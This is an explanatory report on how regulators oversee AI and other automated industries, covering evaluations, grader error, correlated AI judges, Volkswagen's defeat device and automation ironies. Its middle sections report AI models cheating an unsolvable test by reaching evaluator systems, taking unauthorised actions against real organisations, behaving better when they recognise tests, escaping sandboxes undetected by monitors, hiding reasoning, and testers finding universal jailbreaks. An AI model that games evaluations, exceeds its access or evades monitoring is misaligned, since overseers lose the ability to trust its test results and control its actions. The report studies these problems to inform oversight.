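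Two units of the AI Office do most of this work. They employed 71 people when enforcement began, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The 71 include the staff of a unit that handles AI regulation more broadly.

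California relies on reports from developers. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, places the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must produce four kinds of report:

| Report | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| How the company manages catastrophic risks | Public | Reviewed at least once a year |
| What a new model is for, and a summary of its risk assessments | Public | By the time of release |
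| Catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. But the law does not set up a state programme to test models, so the state's information comes mainly from developers' own findings and from whistleblowers, whom the law protects.

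The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, tests models but cannot fine a developer or block a release. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also tests models but does not enforce any law. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, but it can test a model without permission if the developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It did this in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both bodies can warn a developer about a dangerous flaw, but the developer decides what to do about it.

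### An automated evaluation, step by step

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. AISI runs many of its evaluations with Inspect, an open-source framework it released in 2024. In June 2026, AISI also published other parts of its testing software.

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how well a model can find security flaws in software. The evaluator first assembles a set of tasks, such as 200 programs that each contain one known flaw. The numbers in this example are invented. In Inspect, each task pairs instructions for the model with a target, which may be the correct answer or guidance on what a good answer contains.

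Inspect then sends the instructions to the model. If the model is working as an agent, it can request tools, for example to run the program. Inspect carries out the request in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from other systems, and returns the result. The exchange continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, such as a maximum time. Inspect logs the messages and actions so the evaluator can audit them.

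Next, an automated grader marks each answer. If the model only has to name the faulty line of code, a simple program can compare its answer with the target. If it has to explain the flaw, Inspect can use a second AI model to judge the explanation against the guidance.

People then check the grader by marking a random sample of answers themselves. They want to know how often it passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones, because

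observed pass rate = (s × t) + (f × (1 − t))

where t is the true pass rate, s is the share of good answers that the grader passes and f is the share of bad answers that it passes. If s is 95% and f is 10%, the evaluator can work backwards from the observed rate:

| Observed pass rate | True pass rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 59% |
| 12% | about 2% |

The grader's mistakes hardly matter for a model that solves most of the tasks, but if a model solves few of them, most of its apparent successes are wrong answers that the grader passed. Market surveillance has the same base-rate problem with rare offences. A regulator looking for the first signs of a dangerous ability therefore needs a grader that very rarely passes a bad answer.

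The last step is to calculate how much the result could vary by chance. If the model passes 120 of the 200 tasks and the grader makes no mistakes, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 53% to 67%. Running every task five times would produce 1,000 results, but they wouldn't be independent, because a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. Treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow, from 57% to 63%. Inspect can avoid this by averaging the repeated attempts at each task before it calculates the standard error.

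### What still needs experts

Experts have to judge whether the tasks measure anything dangerous, because the calculation cannot show this. A biologist judges whether answering a set of laboratory questions would help someone make a weapon, and a security specialist judges whether the flaws in a test resemble those in real software. Experts also have to give the model suitable tools and instructions, since a poorly equipped model may fail at something it could otherwise do.

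A low score can result from a broken test. AISI describes a cybersecurity evaluation that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model lacked ability.

AISI now uses an automated monitor to search for cheating. Staff revised it several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases it misses. AISI treats the monitor's count as a minimum. To test a monitor against known cases, people must first read enough logs to find some.

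AISI's specialists also test models' safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found some weakness in every system they tested.

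Testing can itself cause harm. In a cybersecurity test that AISI reported in August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

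AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. It explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by then it had tightened control of internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. Stopping for weeks is a problem for a testing body that depends on a short period before release.

### Few developers, many agents

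AISI tested 30-odd systems in two years, about one every three and a half weeks, while FINRA processes hundreds of billions of market events a day. A regulator does not need software to keep track of so few models, and the more urgent problem is learning enough about each one.

Some developers have begun to share more voluntarily. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored those models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The AI Office can compel a developer to give similar access, but it needs specialists to make use of it.

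A careful review may also appear after the developer has replaced the models it covers. METR's reviews of an Anthropic risk report about models from mid-July appeared 14 and 16 weeks later.

Agents can produce far more records than people can read. Anthropic faced this problem when it searched for evaluations in which Claude had reached the internet by mistake. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering material for METR.

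Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. At ten minutes each, the flagged transcripts would have taken people more than 800 years of full-time work to read. However, Claude was checking the work of other Claude models, whose blind spots it might share.

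Those transcripts included training and testing records from a single company. The businesses and individuals who use agents generate many more. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists incidents from 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to other organisations' systems. In the EU, the AI Office supervises applications whose provider also developed the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most others and could face a much larger caseload than the AI Office.

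Developers and governments already use AI to monitor AI, as *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes. A regulator could ask developers for summaries of what their monitors find instead of reading the logs itself. The regulator would then depend on the quality of those monitors, as financial regulators depend on banks' software.

Automated AI research could make it harder for regulators to keep up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If AI helps developers build new models faster, California's quarterly summaries may describe models that a company no longer uses. Regulators that test only before release would also miss any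 harm from developers' earlier internal use of a model.

### Models that recognise tests

An evaluation is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would in normal use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, collected from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use.

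The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, given one random transcript from a test and one from real use, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Both the model and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary conversations, which is a problem for regulators who worry most about agents. The researchers asked the models to make this judgment, so the study does not show how often models make it unprompted.

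More recent tests suggest that some models very often consider whether they are being tested. In one pre-release evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work. That figure includes any runs in which the model considered the possibility but decided the situation was real. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

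A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research and OpenAI altered models' written reasoning so that it either did or did not treat the situation as a test, then let the models continue. The models secretly broke rules less often when the reasoning described a test. A good test result may therefore partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested.

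A model can also mistake reality for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude read in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Making tests more realistic makes them harder for models to recognize, but it could also make models more likely to mistake reality for a test, if they learn that convincing situations are often artificial.

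METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised models' ability to recognise tests as a weakness in the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. To detect this, evaluators can look for mentions of testing in a model's reasoning, or compare its behaviour in tests with logs from normal use. The first method works only if the model writes down that it has noticed the test.

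### Monitors with less to read

Many AI monitors read both an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. This text can reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts on it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a study, published by AISI in May 2026 and based on 25 expert interviews. The study found that current oversight methods largely worked but identified more than 20 ways they could deteriorate.

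By December, several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports results from AISI's tests of models before release.

One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down its working, with difficulty expressed as the estimated time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40-minute problems, while the best earlier model tested had reached about six minutes. As models manage more without written steps, a monitor that reads those steps will reveal less about how they reached a decision.

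In another experiment, researchers told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models followed this instruction better than older ones, but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit the content, the results do not show how often a model would do so on its own.

AISI also tested a monitor that could see only a model's actions. When told to escape the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused the task, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the result is better evidence of what the model could do than of what customers would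 encounter. A newer model from an unnamed developer scored 32%. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that some of the ways developers improve models probably make them harder to monitor. Models that are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of these abilities imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

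AISI saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. It still considers monitoring useful, especially when harmful behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood. A regulator that accepts a developer's monitor as a safeguard would need to have it retested for each new model, because it may miss more than it did on the previous one.

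### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

In its August risk report, Anthropic considered whether misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was low, arguing that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

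In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the section's conclusion as their best guess, but not with much of its reasoning. They based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or on training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

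The reviewers' main reason for reassurance, that the model cannot do much harm, will become less useful as models improve. An evaluation of a model's abilities may be enough to show that it cannot do much harm. Once a model can, a regulator needs evidence that it would not or that someone would stop it, which is where METR found the case weakest.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

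Anthropic has since offered METR better terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report).

Some evidence remains private even though evaluators have more access. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this material could help other developers advance faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The AI Office could demand such material under the AI Act, but its staff would still have to decide which interpretation was right.

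## How oversight fails when both sides are automated

The systems described so far differ in speed, purpose and ownership, but most of them are open to the same few problems.

| Case | What the software does | Who runs it | How fast it acts | Who supplies the data | How it failed, or could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halts | Pauses trading after sharp price moves | Exchanges | Seconds to minutes | Exchanges | A data fault halted about 40 securities in 2024 |
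| Order surveillance | Links order records and flags possible abuse | FINRA and the exchanges | Days | Brokers and exchanges | Ten times the planned data, at a much higher cost |
| Money-laundering monitoring | Flags payments for staff to examine | Banks | Usually after the payment | Banks | TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored |
| Shared radio spectrum | Grants and withdraws permission to transmit | Approved companies | Within five minutes near a radar | Device owners and coastal sensors | Cannot stop unregistered transmitters |
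| Cockpit collision avoidance | Tells pilots to climb or descend | Equipment on each aircraft | Seconds | Transponders on nearby aircraft | One crew followed a controller's contrary order, and 71 people died |
| UK flight planning | Prepares flight plans for controllers | NATS | Seconds | Airlines and Eurocontrol | One plan shut down the system and its backup |
| Drone traffic | Compares flight plans and changes those that conflict | Drone companies and service providers | Before take-off | Drone operators | Cannot see aircraft that share no plan |
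| AI evaluation | Tests what models can do | Developers and government institutes | Often before release | Developers, who provide the models | Models often recognise the tests |

In most of these cases, the people or companies under oversight supply the data. If they leave something out, the software usually raises no alarm, because it has nothing to examine. TD Bank's monitoring raised fewer alarms than it should have for this reason.

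One remedy is to collect two accounts of the same event. Brokers and exchanges both report an order that passes between them, so if a broker leaves it out, the exchange's report has no match. This doesn't work when one company holds all the records. The regulator then needs a measurement the company does not control, like the readings from the coastal sensors that listen for Navy radar, or the independent tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

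### Volkswagen's diesel software

American regulators test a car's exhaust in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the test and fully turned on the emission controls only during it. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. The Congressional Research Service cites reports of 11 million vehicles with the software worldwide.

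The tests that exposed the problem were meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly, not to find fraud, according to a timeline by West Virginia University's emissions research centre, CAFEE (2019). The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, asked the university to test diesels sold in the United States, where limits were strict. The three cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations*.

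For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted each car with portable measuring equipment and drove it on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They also used results from a California state laboratory that had tested both Volkswagens using the official procedure. The standard was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

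| Car | Official test in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | No result reported | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

Thompson and colleagues also drove the second Volkswagen nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. It averaged 0.26 g/km, about 16 times its laboratory result. A cold engine could not explain the difference, because they began the road tests with the engine warm. A check of each car's computer had also found no faults.

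The road results alone did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Even the BMW went far over the limit in the hills, and Carder said in *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (WVU Today, 2017) that it would not be surprising for a car to emit three to four times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The researchers published their report in May 2014, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to using the software until September 2015. The company later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims.

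That month the EPA said it would screen cars for such software. Unannounced tests under varied conditions are harder to cheat, because a manufacturer cannot program a car to recognise a test whose conditions it doesn't know in advance. But the results are also harder to compare. If one car climbs a mountain and another drives on a flat motorway, the regulator has to decide how much extra pollution to allow for the climb. A fixed test avoids this problem, so it makes sense to keep it and add less predictable tests.

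Independent measurements can also show whether a repair worked. In *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness*, Bishop found that after Volkswagen recalled the cars, their on-road nitrogen oxide emissions per unit of fuel fell by 83%, and by 91% among fully repaired vehicles.

AI models that recognise tests create a similar problem, even if nobody programmed them to do so. The nearest equivalent of a road test is to examine what a model does in normal use. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust on a public road, but records of a model's use usually stay with the developer or its customers.

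### Filings written for machines

Companies can also adapt to automated readers without breaking the law. Investors use software to search the reports that US companies file with the SEC for information to trade on. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied whether companies wrote these reports differently when they expected more machine readers.

NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) identifies machine readers indirectly, by looking for internet addresses that downloaded company filings in large batches. Such downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, or from 39% to 78% of all downloads. The paper uses past machine downloads as a measure of how many machine readers a company could expect.

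Companies that expected more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process, for example by labelling tables properly. A one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in machine readability. Ordinary downloads had no meaningful association with machine readability. This kind of adaptation is useful, and regulators often ask for it.

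The companies also changed their tone. In 2011 two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that sound negative in financial documents, and investors began using it in their software. An older list from Harvard covered negative words in general. If companies were writing for machines, they should have started avoiding the words on the new list after 2011 but kept using the Harvard words much as before.

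Until 2010, companies with many machine readers and companies with few followed similar trends in their use of negative words from the new list and the Harvard list. Afterwards, those with many machine readers reduced their use of words on the new list relative to the Harvard words. A one standard deviation increase in the share of machine downloads was associated with a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the new list's share of all words, or 50 fewer negative words in a 50,000-word filing.

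The change is modest, and bulk downloads are an imperfect measure of who reads a filing. But the timing makes other explanations less likely, and Cao and colleagues found a similar shift after Google released BERT, a more advanced language model, in 2018. Filings by companies with more AI-equipped investors then became less negative as measured by BERT. Managers of companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors, according to voice-analysis software.

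The readers in this study mostly served investors, but a regulator that ranks filings by their wording gives companies the same reason to adapt. The regulator could keep its method secret or change it often, but secrecy makes mistakes harder for companies to challenge, and companies can still test drafts on public language models. A more robust approach is to compare the text with evidence that is harder to rewrite, such as payments or later losses. Legal liability may also help, since companies at greater risk of lawsuits adjusted their tone less. Companies that needed to raise money adjusted it more.

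### Two checks with the same blind spot

Regulators can guard against a faulty check by adding a second one, but a single fault may defeat both. When a flight plan caused Britain's flight-planning system to fail, the backup failed on the same plan because it ran the same software. Even two AI models from different companies may share training data and methods, and so make many of the same mistakes.

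Suppose two checks each examine the same 1,000 violations and each misses 100. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 10% of the 100 violations the first missed, so both checks miss 10 violations, or 1% of the total. If the second check instead misses 60% of those 100, both miss 60 violations, or 6% of the total.

| | Independent checks | Checks with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
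| Both catch the violation | 810 | 860 |
| Only one catches it | 180 | 80 |
| Both miss it | 10 | 60 |

Each check has the same accuracy in both columns, but six times as many violations go undetected in the second. The checks with shared blind spots also disagree less often, on 80 cases instead of 180, so a manager who took agreement as a sign of reliability would prefer the worse pair.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the general formula:

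joint misses = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checks' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. When both miss rates are 10%, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09r, and a correlation of about 0.56 gives the 6% in the example.

Several studies have found strong correlations between AI models' mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. (The 60% in the example above is instead the chance that the second check fails at all.) More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

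Adding more models may therefore achieve little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges, models that assess text or other models' answers, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the test items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) similarly found that 17 models that interpret images were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

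A majority vote among models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a vote among 15 models got 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but voting provided no way to tell which model was right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

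### AI judges that favour similar models

An AI judge can also be biased towards models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, a large model from the Chinese Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of those from a large Llama model, made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, scored against known answers, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%.

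This fit a wider pattern in which all nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The relationship remained after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, so it is not explained just by good models and good judges both being right often. A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the wrong answer as correct.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias differently. Judges from four model families compared pairs of answers that they had not written. A candidate model received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the others. The study compared different judges' views of the same candidate so that judges from the strongest family would not look biased just for recognising good answers.

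Hiding which model wrote an answer does not stop AI judges from favoring their own. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer made little difference and, if anything, slightly reduced the bias. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could more easily predict the text of answers from their own model family, which may explain much of the preference.

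A panel from several families should balance some of these biases, but Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons relative to a balanced panel. The order of the answers had a larger effect, since swapping them led a judge to choose a different winner in 55.4% of cases. Asking twice, once in each order, removes this effect but doubles the work and leaves many ties.

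Using different models helps only modestly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. For two checks that each miss 10%, the formula implies that joint misses would fall only from 4.2% to 3.3%. The measured share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a regulator would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on choosing models from different makers.

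Combining models can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent. The paper recommends measuring the correlation between models' errors again whenever a model changes.

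A regulator needs cases with known answers to do this, such as violations that staff have planted. It can also catch some shared errors without knowing the answers by asking each model two opposite questions. If both models say that one payment is larger than another and also that it is smaller, they must have made a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues found that this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It cannot catch models that consistently get the answer backwards.

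Most of these studies used multiple-choice questions or simple claims, and several relied on models that are now well behind the best. The studies do not show how often a regulator's AI and a company's AI would miss the same violations. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be more alike. A physical measurement, a fixed rule or a human reviewer is more likely than another AI model to fail in a different way.

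### Bainbridge's ironies

Human review has its own weaknesses, and automation creates some of them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples from factories, power stations and aircraft to argue that designers often see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and both jobs become harder as the machine improves.

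An operator who takes over needs skills that fade without practice. A failure is also likely to create an unusual situation, which demands more skill than normal operation. Even an expert needs time to understand what is happening. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer does not have that time.

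Watching the machine is no easier. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. And if the company installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, a person cannot check each decision as it happens, so the human monitor has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

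Later evidence supports much of this. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and concluded that computers had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. At Überlingen, the controller did not know that the visual conflict alert was unavailable, the kind of failure Bainbridge had warned about.

In other cases, the immediate problem was too much work rather than lost skill. Bainbridge emphasised workload less. The reviewers of health data who gave up on their software's alerts had too much to look at, unlike the people in the attention experiments, who had too little. When Britain's flight-planning system failed, staff still knew how to enter plans by hand but could not keep up with the traffic.

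Human judgments can also be inconsistent. Awuni and colleagues asked language researchers to compare pairs of AI answers without knowing which models had written them. The two researchers whose judgments they used agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Reasonable people may differ on the general questions used, so agreement on a clear breach of a rule could be much higher. But a regulator that uses human decisions to test its software should first find out how often its own staff agree.

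### Practising for a failure

Bainbridge's main remedy is for operators to practise, either by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is impractical, by training on a simulator. Investigators at a regulator can keep their skills fresh by deciding random samples of cases by hand, which also tests the software, provided that the samples include some planted offences.

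Training cannot simulate faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the argument in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, saying that the usual solutions, including training, written procedures and further automation, can make the original problem worse. For example, a long manual may encourage staff to search for the right page when they should be thinking about a situation it does not cover.

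Some failures also develop too quickly for people to respond. Bainbridge recommends an automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and an automatic response where a failure develops within seconds. If no reliable response is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the system.

Even when people have time to take over, they may be able to handle only part of the normal workload. A manual fallback therefore needs a way to reduce activity to what staff can manage, such as the limits on departures in Britain. Rehearsals should test this and check that staff know whom to call. An exercise with the manufacturer might have shown how long NATS would take to ask it for help, although it would not have revealed the software fault.

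### When instructions conflict

When a person and a machine both give instructions, the situation can become more dangerous than if only one of them did. This happened at Überlingen, where one crew followed the controller and the other followed its cockpit computer. The remedy was a rule that crews follow the cockpit command unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Everyone involved has to learn such a rule before an emergency, through their manuals and their training. Each person also needs to know when a conflicting instruction exists. At Überlingen, the controller was unaware of the conflicting instruction.

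Giving the same system priority in every situation is also risky. The cockpit computer is the better guide in the last half-minute, but it has too little information about the wider traffic to plan routes well. Similarly, a regulator might let software pause an activity at once but leave the decision to ban it to people. The rule would need to state who can lift the pause, since a mistaken pause could otherwise last as long as a ban.

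### Alerts and costs that grow with the industry

Companies that automate can produce far more activity for a regulator to examine. Constant price updates by trading programs swelled the Consolidated Audit Trail, and banks with cheap reporting software can be tempted to report too much. If the regulator then automates its review, companies have even less reason to limit what they send.

One remedy is to charge companies for the work they create, as Takáts suggested for bank reports. But a high fee could discourage useful reports, and the long dispute over who should pay for the audit trail shows how hard it is to agree on a formula. Collecting less data is simpler, but the regulator risks missing records it will need later, because it cannot know in advance which ones will matter.

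When a company makes many copies of the same product, the regulator can avoid much of this cost by testing a few. The West Virginia researchers needed to test only two Volkswagens because other cars of the same model ran the same software. Their project received about $69,000, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). That is about 12 cents for each of the 590,000 American vehicles the case eventually covered, though the official investigations cost more.

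Copies of an AI model are identical too, so evaluating one can reveal something about all of them. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and data each user gives it, so two copies may act very differently. A regulator that wants to know what agents actually do will need to examine some records of their use. Checking only a random sample would cost less but could easily miss a rare and serious problem.

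## Proposals for automating AI regulation, and their legal limits

Some proposals would help regulators of AI cope with a growing workload by automating more of it. AI could help companies comply with the rules, help officials supervise them, or make some regulatory decisions itself. Other proposals would slow the industry down so that people can keep up. US law gives agencies wide freedom to use software to choose whom to investigate, but much less to let it decide a case.

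### Making compliance cheaper

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that progress in AI will make AI regulation cheaper. They are legal scholars who usually take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI. Under what they call automated compliance, a developer would use AI to test its models for dangerous abilities, write the reports the law requires, watch for security incidents and notify the regulator. They cite estimates that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, and that financial-crime compliance costs $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada. Start-ups would benefit most, because large companies can already afford compliance staff.

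In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) expects the cost of compliance to fall so close to zero that lawmakers could ignore it. Ohm counts only the paperwork and analysis, not the cost of changing a product to meet a standard. O'Keefe and Frazier think larger costs will remain because some safety tests need people to attack a model, compliance work takes engineers' time away from products, and AI cannot shorten a six-month wait that a rule imposes.

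Ohm argues that if AI turns out to be too unreliable for routine paperwork, governments have even more reason to regulate it. That may be true, but compliance would then stay expensive. Ohm also warns that cheap compliance could tempt lawmakers to write rules too complex for people to understand. Reports could also become less informative. In Takáts's model, banks report everything once reporting costs almost nothing. Similarly, a long risk assessment is weak evidence of careful thought if a developer's AI can write one in a minute.

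### Delaying a rule until a tool exists

Lawmakers may burden companies for little benefit if they regulate too early, or act only after harm has occurred if they wait. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exported certain models' weights without permission. It would cover models that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and could substantially help a person without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the US secretary of commerce found that an automated tool could identify these models. The tool would have to:

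- wrongly flag at most 1% of the models that the law does not cover
- miss at most 1% of the models that it does cover
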